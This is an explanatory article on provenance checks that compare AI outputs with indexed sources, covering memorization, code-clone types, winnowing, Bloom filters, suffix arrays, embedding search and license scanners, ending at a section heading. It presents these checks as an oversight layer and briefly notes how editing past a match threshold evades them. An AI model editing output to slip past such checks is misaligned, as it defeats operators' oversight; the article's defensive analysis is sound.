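# Checking AI outputs against known sources as a safety mechanism

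## What is a provenance check on a model's output?

A provenance check compares an AI model's output with an index of known sources before or while a system delivers that output. The index is a searchable record of existing material, such as public source code, published books or the model's own training data. Operators use these checks mainly to catch copied code and text, because copying raises copyright and licensing problems. The checks also matter for AI safety because an automatic comparison between a model and its user is a simple oversight layer, a control that works from outside the model and still applies when training has not made the model behave as intended. Much of the evidence on how well source matching works comes from an older technology, the license scanner, which finds third-party code in a software project and reports its license terms.

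Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that reads dates from a file. The model generates twelve lines. Before they appear on the screen, software outside the model cuts them into short pieces and looks the pieces up in the index. It finds a run of 170 characters that also occurs in a public project. The system treats an output as matching a source if the length or degree of similarity is above a set level, called the match threshold. If the operator has set the threshold at 150 characters, this run counts as a match. The system can then block the twelve lines, show them with a label naming the project and its license, have the model write another version, or deliver them unchanged and log the match for later review.

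GitHub, the code-hosting company behind the Copilot assistant, built a filter that blocks or labels matches of about that length. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for prose that labels matches without blocking them. It highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and shows the reader the documents that contain them.

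Several other techniques deal with where a text came from, but none of them involves searching for an earlier work that the output matches. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that someone with the right key can later recognise the output as machine-made. Content credentials are signed records attached to a file, showing who or what made it and how it was edited. A detector of AI-written text estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a passage.

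### Why models reproduce their sources

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking among the likely ones. Training raises the probabilities of the sequences in the training data. For some sequences it raises them so far that the model, given the opening of a passage, will write out the rest. This is memorization, a model's retention of training material closely enough to reproduce it. The probability that a model writes a particular passage *y* after a prompt *p* is a product over the passage's tokens:

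q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × q(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) × …

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will produce a particular 10-token run about 35% of the time and a particular 50-token run about 0.5% of the time. To produce the 50-token run more often than not, it must give each correct token a probability of nearly 0.99. A verbatim run is therefore weak evidence of memorization when it is short and good evidence when it is long.

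*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, reports that larger models memorize more, as do models whose training data contains many duplicates. In one experiment the survey covers, models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained after duplicates were removed. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the passages a small open model could complete word for word included many license notices and other boilerplate. Models can also memorize whole books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to generate a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that was a 99.2% match to the original.

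A provenance check on outputs can only examine the memorized text that a model produces. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that a Llama model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

Models also reproduce some existing text in response to ordinary requests. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading chatbots of that year on everyday tasks, such as writing a tutorial or a letter. On average, 8–15% of their text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. People writing on comparable tasks mostly produced no such strings, although a few film reviewers had plagiarised heavily. In a narrower test of newer models,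 *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by five models with paired human stories and found a shared run of at least 13 words, beyond what chance pairings produced, in 0.4–1.2% of cases.

Asking a model to avoid copying, or to say what it copied, is unreliable. Aerni and colleagues found that prompts encouraging originality lowered the average overlap but did not stop the occasional very long reproduction. Assistants that supply links for their code often supply irrelevant ones. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, cite a study in which up to 48% of the links from Google's Gemini were unrelated to the code. *CodeGenLink* (2025), an extension for Copilot, therefore treats a model's links as candidates and runs its own similarity comparison on them.

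Developers can also reduce memorization during training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose training objective left out selected tokens. The model's recall of test passages from old books stayed at the level of unrelated text, no matter how often the passages had appeared in training. Only those who train a model can use this method, so an operator who deploys a finished model has to put the check outside it.

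### Errors in both directions

A false negative is copied material that the check misses. A false positive is material that the check flags but that was not copied from the named source. Recall is the share of real copies that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real copies.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain copied material, and a check flags 120 outputs, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90% (90 of 100) and its precision is 75% (90 of 120). If copying were ten times rarer, the same check would flag 9 of the 10 copies and still flag about 30 outputs that contain no copied material. Recall would stay at 90%, but precision would drop to 23% (about 9 of 39). A check that looks accurate on a test set with many copies can therefore produce mostly false alarms in real use if copying is rarer there.

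Lowering the match threshold to shorter strings catches more copies but also raises more false alarms. Aerni and colleagues found that almost every chatbot answer contained a 30-character string that existed online, while about 2.5% contained a 100-character string and about 0.01% contained a 1,000-character string.

A short match is also weaker evidence of copying than a long one. Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of passages from its training data and in 1.84% of passages from articles dated after its training data ended, which it could not have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent copying at that length was just predictable prose. At 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

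Changing the threshold doesn't help when a copy's source is missing from the index. The other copies a check can miss are those whose source is indexed but whose wording has changed.

### Four classes of copy

Researchers who study copied code, which they call code clones, sort copies into four types by how much has changed. The definitions here follow Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*. Take a Python function that returns the largest item in a list:

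```python
def largest(items):
    ranked = sorted(items)
    return ranked[-1]
```

An exact copy (Type 1) differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def largest(items):
    ranked = sorted( items )   # smallest first
    return ranked[-1]
```

A renamed copy (Type 2) also has different names or literal values:

```python
def top(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[-1]
```

In a near-miss copy (Type 3) someone has added, removed or altered statements. Here the second line now sorts by absolute value, so the function does a slightly different job:

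```python
def top(xs):
    s = sorted(xs, key=abs)
    return s[-1]
```

A same-function copy (Type 4) does what the original does with different code:

```python
def peak(values):
    first, *rest = values
    return max(first, peak(rest)) if rest else first
```

Clone researchers usually report only clones of at least six lines or 50 tokens, according to *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025). By that convention, no version of this function is long enough to count as a clone, even the exact copy.

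The first two types are well defined. The border between the other two is vague, because there is no agreed limit on how many statements can change before a copy stops being a near-miss, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same thing. These problems have made tests of clone detectors less reliable. BigCloneBench, a collection of Java methods, is a standard test. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 pairs from its least similar band, all labelled as true clones, and estimated that 93.9% of such pairs do not do the same thing. They judge that the mislabelling could affect results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed, so high published scores for finding same-function copies deserve suspicion.

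A model can restructure code it has memorized without anyone asking it to. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave open models the opening line of a function from the training data, plus some of the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorized if the two versions behaved alike in at least 80% of runs, the texts differed substantially, and a comparison model without the same exposure to that data failed to match the behaviour. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, and text matching missed over 90% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. Because they selected functions with distinctive logic and took the prompts from the training data, these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday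 use.

### Resemblance, origin and permission

A provenance check measures how closely a model's output resembles a known source. Determining whether the output came from that source, or whether its use is permitted, requires further evidence. People who cite a match, or the absence of one, often confuse these three questions.

A dispute in March 2026 concerned chardet, a widely used Python library. Its maintainer had released a new version under the permissive MIT license after twenty years under the LGPL, which requires derived works to keep the same terms. The maintainer described the release as a ground-up rewrite made with an AI coding agent. The original author objected that people exposed to the old code were still bound by its license. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions.

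That figure shows how similar the code is, at least as JPlag measures it, but not where the code came from. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* by having agents rewrite other projects with access to the original code. Of 54 such rewrites, 22 scored no higher against their own original than unrelated projects can score against each other. They conclude that a high score is evidence of copying, while a low one is evidence of neither copying nor independence.

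Even a word-for-word match may not show where a model learned the words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete exactly, deleted every exact copy of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages, some because near-duplicates remained in the data and others because they were predictable. When the researchers also deleted partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Cooper and colleagues object to treating such results as proof that models reproduce text they never saw, because a model trained on a near-duplicate has, for practical purposes, seen the passage. On either view, an output can exactly match one document when the model learned the words from another. OLMoTrace's developers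 therefore warn against treating its matches as causes of the output.

Permission to copy depends on facts outside the text. A programmer may copy an MIT-licensed function in full if they include the license notice, so an exact match with a known source can be lawful. The license can also be hard to identify. GitHub reported that code matching Copilot's suggestions often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, under licenses that sometimes conflict.

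### What an oversight layer has to do

Catching the odd accidental copy is a modest job. To serve as a layer of oversight, a check would have to meet four demands.

To work as a safety mechanism, a provenance check would have to cover all of a model's outputs. A check on the suggestions in a code editor misses code that the same model writes in a chat window, or that an agent saves straight to disk. Coverage also depends on which sources are in the index. When a developer keeps its training data secret, as Gurioli and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot search it for sources and have to rely on whatever public material they can collect.

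To serve as a safety mechanism, a provenance check would have to work without the model's cooperation. It has an advantage here because it only compares the output with an index of known sources. The comparison works the same way whether the model cites its sources correctly, misreports them, or has no record of them.

To serve as a safety mechanism, a provenance check would have to work even when someone tries to evade it. Recall measured on accidental copies is a poor guide to this, because a person or model that knows the threshold can keep changing a passage until it scores below it. Recall should instead be measured against an opponent who can try repeatedly.

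The check would also have to make its failures visible. Users tend to report false positives, because they notice when their code disappears. A false negative looks the same as an original output that passed correctly, and the log records nothing in either case. An operator therefore can't calculate recall from the check's own records, which show the copies it caught but not how many it missed. To estimate recall, the operator has to plant known copies among the outputs, or examine a sample of what got through with a slower, more thorough method.

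## How does a filter decide that an output matches a source?

A filter cannot reread trillions of tokens of source material for every output, so its operator has to prepare an index in advance that allows each check to take only a few quick lookups. Winnowing keeps a selection of short numbers computed from each source. A Bloom filter keeps only a table of ones and zeros. A suffix array keeps the full text and a sorted list of every position in it. Embedding search keeps a list of coordinates that a neural network computes for each document. The information a method discards at this stage determines which copies it can miss and whether it can identify the source of a match.

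### Normalization

Most filters first remove differences that should not affect the result, a step called normalization. For prose, this usually means deleting spaces and punctuation and converting everything to lower case. For code, a filter can also delete comments and replace every variable name with the same letter. The operator has to normalize the index and the outputs in the same way, or even exact copies may fail to match.

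The function `largest`, from the earlier example of the four classes of copy, shows how much depends on this step. Without spaces, line breaks and comments, it becomes `deflargest(items):ranked=sorted(items)returnranked[-1]`, a string of 54 characters. The exact copy becomes the same string. The renamed copy becomes `deftop(xs):s=sorted(xs)returns[-1]`, and the longest runs it shares with the original, `=sorted(` and `s)return`, have only 8 characters each. If the filter also replaces every name the programmer chose with V, both versions become the same string, `defV(V):V=sorted(V)returnV[-1]`.

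| Version compared with the original | Longest shared run, names kept | Longest shared run, names replaced by V |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 54 characters | 30 characters |
| Renamed copy | 8 | 30 |
| Near-miss copy | 8 | 18 |
| Same-function copy | 6 | 9 |

Replacing names also makes unrelated code look alike. The same-function copy shares 9 characters with the original, `defV(V):V`, which could open any function that takes one argument and begins by setting a variable. Heavier normalization therefore needs a longer match threshold.

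A filter that ignores differences in names can need only a slightly longer minimum match. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), describe MOSS, an online service that looks for plagiarism in programming assignments. Early versions matched two passages only if a consistent renaming turned one into the other. Replacing all names with a single constant and lengthening the minimum match by one character worked just as well.

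### Winnowing

Winnowing cuts the normalized text into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or tokens. It then turns each n-gram into a hash, a number that is always the same for the same n-gram. Storing every hash would make the index larger than the documents, so winnowing keeps only some of the hashes as each document's fingerprints.

The method has two settings: *k*, the length of each n-gram, and *w*, the number of neighbouring hashes that it considers at a time. Schleimer and colleagues illustrate it with a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run", using k = 5 and w = 4. After normalization the line is `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. It contains 17 overlapping 5-grams, shown here with hash values invented for the example:

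```
adoru  dorun  orunr  runru  unrun  nrunr  runru  unrun  nruna
   77     74     42     17     98     50     17     98      8

runad  unado  nador  adoru  dorun  orunr  runru  unrun
   88     67     39     77     74     42     17     98
```

A window four hashes wide slides along the list one hash at a time. In each window, winnowing keeps the smallest hash, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so it keeps 17. The same 17 is the smallest hash in the second and third windows, so they add nothing. The fourth holds 17, 98, 50 and 17, so it keeps the right-hand 17. After all 14 windows, the fingerprints are 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17. The index stores each one with its position so that the system can show where a match occurred.

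Suppose a model now writes "They do run, run!", which becomes `theydorunrun`. It shares the 8 characters `dorunrun` with the song. The last four 5-grams of the output are `dorun`, `orunr`, `runru` and `unrun`, with the hashes 74, 42, 17 and 98. These four hashes form a complete window, from which winnowing keeps the 17. The song contains the same window, and winnowing kept the same 17 from it, so a lookup finds the match.

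Any shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters leaves at least one shared fingerprint. A run of *t* characters contains t − k + 1 overlapping n-grams of length k, so a run of w + k − 1 characters contains exactly *w*, enough to fill one window in both texts. The choice of hash depends only on the contents of the window, so both texts keep the same one. With k = 5 and w = 4, the guarantee covers shared runs of at least 8 characters.

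Winnowing may or may not record a shorter run. The 7 characters `orunrun` produce only the three hashes 42, 17 and 98. If the hashes immediately before and after them in the output are both below 17, winnowing will keep those instead and record nothing from the shared run. A run of fewer than 5 characters contains no complete 5-gram, so it can't produce a genuine match.

A wider window shrinks the index but raises the length at which a match is guaranteed to be detected. When the window moves one step, its old and new positions together cover w + 1 hashes. The step adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes is at one of the two ends, which has probability 2/(w + 1) for random hashes. That is 40% for w = 4 and about 2% for w = 100. Schleimer and colleagues tested winnowing on 500,000 web pages with w = 100 and k = 50, and it kept 1.99% of the hashes. At those settings, any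 match of at least 149 characters is guaranteed to be detected.

Simpler ways of choosing hashes offer no such guarantee. Keeping every fiftieth hash fails if someone inserts a character at the start of a document, because every later position shifts. Keeping every hash divisible by 50 avoids that problem but can leave long gaps. On the same web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters with no such hash.

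### From shared fingerprints to a match

To check an output, the system looks up its fingerprints in the index, groups the hits by document and ranks the documents. One common score is Jaccard similarity, the number of fingerprints two texts share divided by the number of distinct fingerprints across both. This score suits texts of similar length. If an output has 12 fingerprints and all of them occur in a file with 600, the Jaccard similarity is only 2%, even though the whole output may be a copy. Another score, containment, divides the number of shared fingerprints by the number in the output, which gives 100% here. An operator who wants to catch small excerpts from large files needs containment.

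Practical systems also discard very common hashes. Phrases such as `s)return` occur in many programs, so looking them up takes time and does little to identify the source. But a run is guaranteed only one shared fingerprint. If the system drops 17 as too common, it misses the 8 characters that the output shared with the song. The guarantee then covers only runs with a shared fingerprint rare enough to stay in the index.

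Gurioli and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring common hashes in their system for tracing code. When they ignored only hashes that occurred in more than 2% of documents, the true source was among the 100 best candidates in 90.7% of searches. This fell to 80.7% with a cutoff of 0.5%, and to 33.6% with a cutoff of 0.1%. Their winnowing baseline also stopped after 64 lookups per output, so it could also miss the fingerprint that would identify the source. MOSS discards material more selectively. An instructor can supply code that every student is expected to use, and the service ignores matches with it.

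Schleimer and colleagues write that MOSS users had never reported a false positive caused by colliding hashes, and that every reported false negative turned out to be a software bug or a misunderstanding. This supports the guarantee for unbroken runs, but it is weaker evidence about copying in general, because instructors can only report missed copies they find in some other way.

### Bloom filters

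A Bloom filter checks only whether an n-gram occurs anywhere in the index. It consists of a row of *m* bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions, each of which turns an n-gram into a position in the row. To add an n-gram, the software computes its positions and sets those bits to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions the same way and checks whether all of those bits are 1.

In a Bloom filter with 16 bits and three hash functions, adding one n-gram might set bits 2, 7 and 11 to 1, and adding another might set bits 4, 7 and 13. If a third n-gram maps to bits 2, 5 and 11, it cannot have been added, because bit 5 is still 0. If a fourth maps to bits 2, 4 and 13, the filter reports a match because all three bits are 1, even though that n-gram was never added. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives, but it never gives false negatives for the items stored in it, because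 bits never change back to 0.

Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, derive how large the table must be. Suppose it holds *N* n-grams and uses *h* hash functions. The chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−hN/m). A lookup for an absent n-gram goes wrong only if all *h* of its bits are 1, so the error rate is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−hN/m))^h

This is lowest when half the bits are 1, which happens when h = (m/N) ln 2. The error rate is then (1/2)^h, and solving for the size gives

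m = −N ln(p) / (ln 2)²

For a billion n-grams and an error rate of 1%, ln(p) is −4.605 and (ln 2)² is 0.4805, so the filter needs about 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 GB, and seven hash functions. The length of the n-grams doesn't affect the filter's size, because it stores none of their text. Reducing the error rate tenfold adds 4.8 bits per n-gram.

The formula holds only if the operator estimates *N* correctly. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, reports a test of a filter sized for 30 billion n-grams at an error rate of 0.1%. The data held far more n-grams, and by the end 91% of the bits were 1. With the ten hash functions that suit a 0.1% target, a filter that full would wrongly report about 39% of absent n-grams as present. An operator who keeps adding sources to an index therefore has to rebuild the filter from time to time. Removing a source also requires a rebuild, because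 clearing its bits could erase other n-grams that share them.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole output. A passage of 249 characters contains 200 overlapping 50-character n-grams. If each lookup has an independent 1% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A filter that blocked an output after a single hit would block about 87% of completely original passages of this length. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that to 18%.

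Requiring several consecutive hits works much better. The probability that two given neighbouring lookups both give false hits is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The passage has 199 neighbouring pairs, so the chance of at least one false pair is about 2%. For three in a row, the chance is about 0.02%. Requiring three hits raises the length of the shortest copy the filter can catch only from 50 to 52 characters.

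Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, tested this approach on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. To save space, they stored only n-grams that lie end to end, instead of every overlapping one. A copied run must then be at least 99 characters long to guarantee that it contains a complete stored 50-character n-gram, and 149 to guarantee two. They checked the filter with newspaper articles published three years after the Pile was compiled. Isolated false hits occurred at a rate of 0.07%, slightly below the 0.1% they had designed for, and no hits formed a chain.

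Chaining removes false matches caused by hashing, but it can still leave real matches that occur by coincidence. The new articles contained the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center", which is exactly 50 characters long with its punctuation and also occurs in the Pile. The filter correctly reported the match, although no one had copied anything. A standard license notice would likewise produce a long chain of correct hits.

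The guarantee of no false negatives also applies only to what the operator stored. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that saves space by storing only n-grams that occur more than once in the training data, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. Such a filter can miss a passage that occurs only once.

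A Bloom filter doesn't record where a match came from, so it can be used to block an output but not to name the source project and its license. It also can't be used to determine whether consecutive n-grams came from one document or several. For these reasons, *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open code model, pairs a Bloom filter with a searchable index of the training data. The filter provides a quick first check, and users can then search the index for the source.

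### Suffix arrays and OLMoTrace

A suffix array makes it possible to find the longest exact match of any length, without choosing *n* beforehand. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, give the example of the string `aabaca`, whose six suffixes sort as follows, with positions counted from 0:

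```
5   a
0   aabaca
1   abaca
3   aca
2   baca
4   ca
```

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in the sorted list. For example, all four occurrences of `a` are in the first four rows. To find a phrase, the software compares it with the entry in the middle of the list to determine which half it belongs in, then repeats the process on that half. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 such steps.

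Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on this index. For each position in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the training data. It searches once for the whole remainder of the answer, rather than for one token, then two, then three, until nothing matches. The whole remainder almost never occurs in the data, but the search still shows where it would fall in the sorted list of suffixes. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the remainder must be immediately before or after that place.

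Searching for `acb` in the example shows why. It would fall between `aca` and `baca`. It shares its first two letters with `aca` and has no opening letters in common with `baca`, so the longest match is `ac`. Any suffix further away in the list would share no more opening letters with `acb` than the neighbour on the same side does.

OLMoTrace runs these searches in parallel, one for each position, and drops any span that lies inside a longer one. Spans must also consist of whole words and cannot continue past a full stop or line break. A copied paragraph therefore appears as a series of matching sentences, and copied code as a series of matching lines.

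Nearly every answer contains many such spans, most of them ordinary phrases. To find the interesting ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. A span of four common tokens that each make up 1% of the data has a product of one in 100 million. A span of two rare tokens, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, has a product of one in 10 billion, so it ranks higher despite being shorter. Liu and colleagues first tried ranking by length alone, but that retrieved less relevant documents.

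OLMoTrace keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each span, merges overlapping spans, and sorts the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the question and answer. Because the number of spans depends on the length of the answer, it can highlight passages even in a wholly original text. That is reasonable for a tool that helps readers explore training data, but a filter that blocks outputs would also need to set a minimum length or rarity for spans.

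Exact search is very sensitive to small edits because each renamed variable interrupts the matching span. As Gurioli and colleagues explain, a longer piece of renamed code breaks into short fragments that occur in many files, so the true source no longer ranks first. Winnowing is less affected because it counts shared fingerprints wherever they occur and does not need one long match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that compares raw bytes instead of tokens, but it still looks for exact matches and so has the same problem.

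### Embedding search

Embedding search looks for documents that are similar overall, even if they share no long run of text. A neural network called an encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its coordinates in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the embeddings of related documents closer together and those of unrelated documents farther apart.

Gurioli and colleagues trained an encoder for code that produces 1,024 numbers per document. They gave it 60-token fragments together with the complete snippets the fragments came from, and rewarded it for placing each fragment near its own snippet and away from the others. In half of the training pairs they replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, so that the encoder would learn to look past renaming. The resulting system checks a piece of generated code in four steps:

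1. The encoder computes the embedding of the generated code.
2. A database finds the 100 indexed snippets whose embeddings are most similar to it.
3. The software computes winnowing fingerprints for the generated code and for those 100 snippets.
4. It ranks the snippets by Jaccard similarity and shows the user the best matches.

The second step measures similarity by the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

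cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. To avoid calculating this for every document, the database links each embedding to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards those closest to the output's embedding. This is fast but can miss the best match.

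The fingerprint comparison cannot recover a source that the first search missed. On average, the true source was among the 100 candidates in 79.4% of searches, including searches for fragments as short as seven tokens. Asking for 200 candidates raised the rate to 81.6% but did not improve the final ranking.

Unlike winnowing, embedding search doesn't guarantee that it will find every match above a certain length. Nobody can predict which copies an encoder will place near their sources, so an operator has to measure this on examples. The search also returns 100 nearest neighbours for every output, even when the index doesn't contain a source for it, so a further threshold is needed to decide whether any of them match.

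### Setting the match threshold

Marone and Van Durme tested whether 50 characters were enough to identify a document by measuring what share of the n-grams in a large part of the Pile also occurred elsewhere in it. The share was 79% for 10-character n-grams, 7.5% for 25-character ones and 1.6% for 50-character ones. Some of these repeats are copied text, so coincidental matches are rarer than the figures suggest.

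A filter that requires a long run of matching characters is easy to defeat with light editing. Suppose someone copies 1,000 characters and changes every fortieth one. The copy is still 97.5% identical to its source, but its unchanged runs are only 39 characters long. A filter that requires 50 matching characters in a row finds nothing, while one that requires 25 finds every run.

Schleimer and colleagues believe that each type of document has a fairly sharp threshold for match length. In their experience with MOSS, matches above that length were usually copies, and lowering the threshold slightly produced many obvious false positives. They base this on looking through results, not on a formal experiment. The right threshold differed between document types, so one that works for student programs may be wrong for news articles or configuration files.

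An operator can also set one length for detecting matches and a longer one for acting on them. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look up 25-character n-grams, merge consecutive hits into longer quotes, and measure risk by quotes of more than 50 or 100 characters. The short hits show how far a quotation extends, but no single hit triggers a response. Some names and fixed expressions still exceed such a limit.

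When a system uses two methods in sequence, the first needs a more lenient threshold for a match. If a quick check flags 95% of copies and a closer comparison confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90% of copies overall. The closer comparison can remove false positives but cannot recover copies that the quick check missed.

The table shows which classes of copy each method can detect in principle, if the source is in the index and the match is long enough to exceed the threshold.

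| Method | Exact copy | Renamed copy | Near-miss copy | Same-function copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnowing | Yes, guaranteed from w + k − 1 characters if the index keeps every fingerprint | Yes, if normalization replaces names; otherwise only through unchanged stretches | Through unchanged stretches | No |
| Bloom filter of n-grams | Yes, but without naming the source | Yes, if normalization replaces names | Through unchanged stretches of at least n characters | No |
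| Suffix array | Yes, at any length | Only in fragments, unless normalization replaces names | Through unchanged stretches | No |
| Embedding search, then fingerprints | Usually, with no guaranteed length | Usually, if training included renamed code | Possibly | The embedding may find it, but the fingerprints will rank it low |

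## How often do license scanners miss copied code that has been changed?

Published estimates of the miss rate range from about 6% to about half, even for a single tool. The developers of CENTRIS, a scanner for C and C++ code, reported a recall of 94%. Two other teams tested it on different collections and measured 57% and 49%. The three teams counted different things as misses, so how well their figures apply to checks on a model's output depends on what each team counted.

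### Reading licenses and matching code

A license scanner looks for license files and for notices inside source files, then compares their wording with known licenses. This works only if whoever copied the code also kept the notice. The scanner also compares a project's source files with an index of other projects, which can reveal code copied without a notice. A provenance check on a model's output depends on this kind of code matching.

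Once a tool has the right page, it makes fairly few errors in reading the license. *CodeGenLink*, the Copilot extension that looks for the likely origin of generated code, first looks up a repository's license on GitHub. If none is recorded, it runs Google's License Classifier on the license file. For Stack Overflow it uses the site's standard license, and on most other pages it searches for license names. Its developers checked the results by hand and found 6 wrong licenses among 109 in one set and 11 among 131 in another, or 7% overall. Usually the tool had picked up the web page's license instead of the license for the code on it. For more than half of the links, many of them to blogs and tutorials, it found no license.

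Matching code is much harder. Researchers have studied it most closely in C and C++, where programmers often copy source files into their projects because the languages have no standard package manager to record what a project uses.

### How CENTRIS recognises a changed library

*Centris* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool designed to detect copied components even after programmers have changed them. A component is a third-party project whose code appears, in whole or in part, in another project. CENTRIS splits every indexed project into functions, removes comments and whitespace, and computes a locality-sensitive hash for each function. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely when one character changes, a locality-sensitive hash changes only slightly, so the distance between two hashes indicates how much the functions differ. CENTRIS treats functions at distance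 0 as identical, those at distances up to 30 as similar, and the rest as different.

It then calculates how much of the indexed project reappears in the software under examination:

share = (functions found in both) / (functions in the indexed project)

If the share is at least 10%, CENTRIS reports the project as a component. Woo and colleagues chose this threshold because with lower ones, routine code that unrelated projects have in common caused many false reports.

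This comparison would still fail badly on nested components, which are projects inside other projects. For example, the database ArangoDB and the cryptocurrency project Ripple both contain code from another project, RocksDB. A simple comparison finds the same RocksDB functions in both and wrongly reports Ripple as a component of ArangoDB. A popular library can cause one such false report for every indexed project that contains it.

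CENTRIS prevents this by deleting borrowed functions from each project's entry in the index. It works out which project borrowed a function by comparing the dates of the earliest releases that contain it. If the shared functions appeared in RocksDB first, CENTRIS keeps them in RocksDB's entry and deletes them from Ripple's, so that only Ripple's own code can match Ripple.

Deleting borrowed code also helps CENTRIS find partial copies. ArangoDB contains less than 4% of the functions in Velocypack, well below the threshold for reporting a component. But many of Velocypack's functions came from GoogleTest, a testing library. Without those, the share rises to 12%, and CENTRIS reports Velocypack.

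### What CENTRIS found

Woo and colleagues ran CENTRIS on 10,241 popular C and C++ projects from GitHub, with 229,326 versions and 80 billion lines of code. It reported 14,997 reused components, and 44% of the projects contained at least one. The copy differed from the original in 95% of cases.

Most of these changes were omissions. Of the modified copies, 97% lacked some of the original functions, 53% had at least one edited function, and 26% had moved or renamed files. On average, developers kept about half of the original code and changed about 5%. A typical modified copy therefore still contained many unchanged functions, which makes it much easier to recognise than a thorough rewrite.

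CENTRIS found 29 components in ArangoDB, for example, 22 of them modified. ArangoDB's developers had kept 2,211 functions of the data transfer library Curl unchanged, edited 26 and left out one. DéjàVu, an earlier tool for mapping duplicate code across GitHub, reported 422 components there, but 411 were false positives.

Woo and colleagues compared the two tools on ArangoDB and three other projects that contain many components. DéjàVu's software was not public, so they used its published results from 2016. DéjàVu reports a match when the similarity between two projects exceeds a chosen level, and they compared results at three levels.

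| Tool and setting | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENTRIS | 87 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| CENTRIS without deleting borrowed code | 87 | 1,706 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| DéjàVu, 50% similarity | 35 | 870 | 52 | 4% | 40% |
| DéjàVu, 80% similarity | 22 | 292 | 65 | 7% | 25% |
| DéjàVu, 100% similarity | 14 | 0 | 73 | 100% | 16% |

Deleting borrowed code cut CENTRIS's false reports from 1,706 to 5, so nested components had caused nearly all of them. With a strict threshold of 100% similarity, DéjàVu made no false reports but missed many components. It found only 14, the same as the number of unmodified copies in the four projects. CENTRIS's perfect recall is less informative, because the list of real components contained only those that CENTRIS itself had found, and DéjàVu added none.

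The 94% recall is similarly limited because it measures only how many of the copies CENTRIS can recognise survive its 10% threshold. Woo and colleagues couldn't know every component in 10,241 projects, so they counted as missed only the 861 correct components that CENTRIS would have found with no threshold but lost at 10%. They did not count components that were missing from the index or whose functions had all changed too much for the hashes to match. Recall across all copies must therefore be lower than 94%.

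The 91% precision figure is better supported. Automatic checks of file paths, header files and license or README files confirmed 8,066 of the 14,997 reports. Two people spent two weeks reviewing the remaining 6,931 and rejected 1,421.

### What other teams measured

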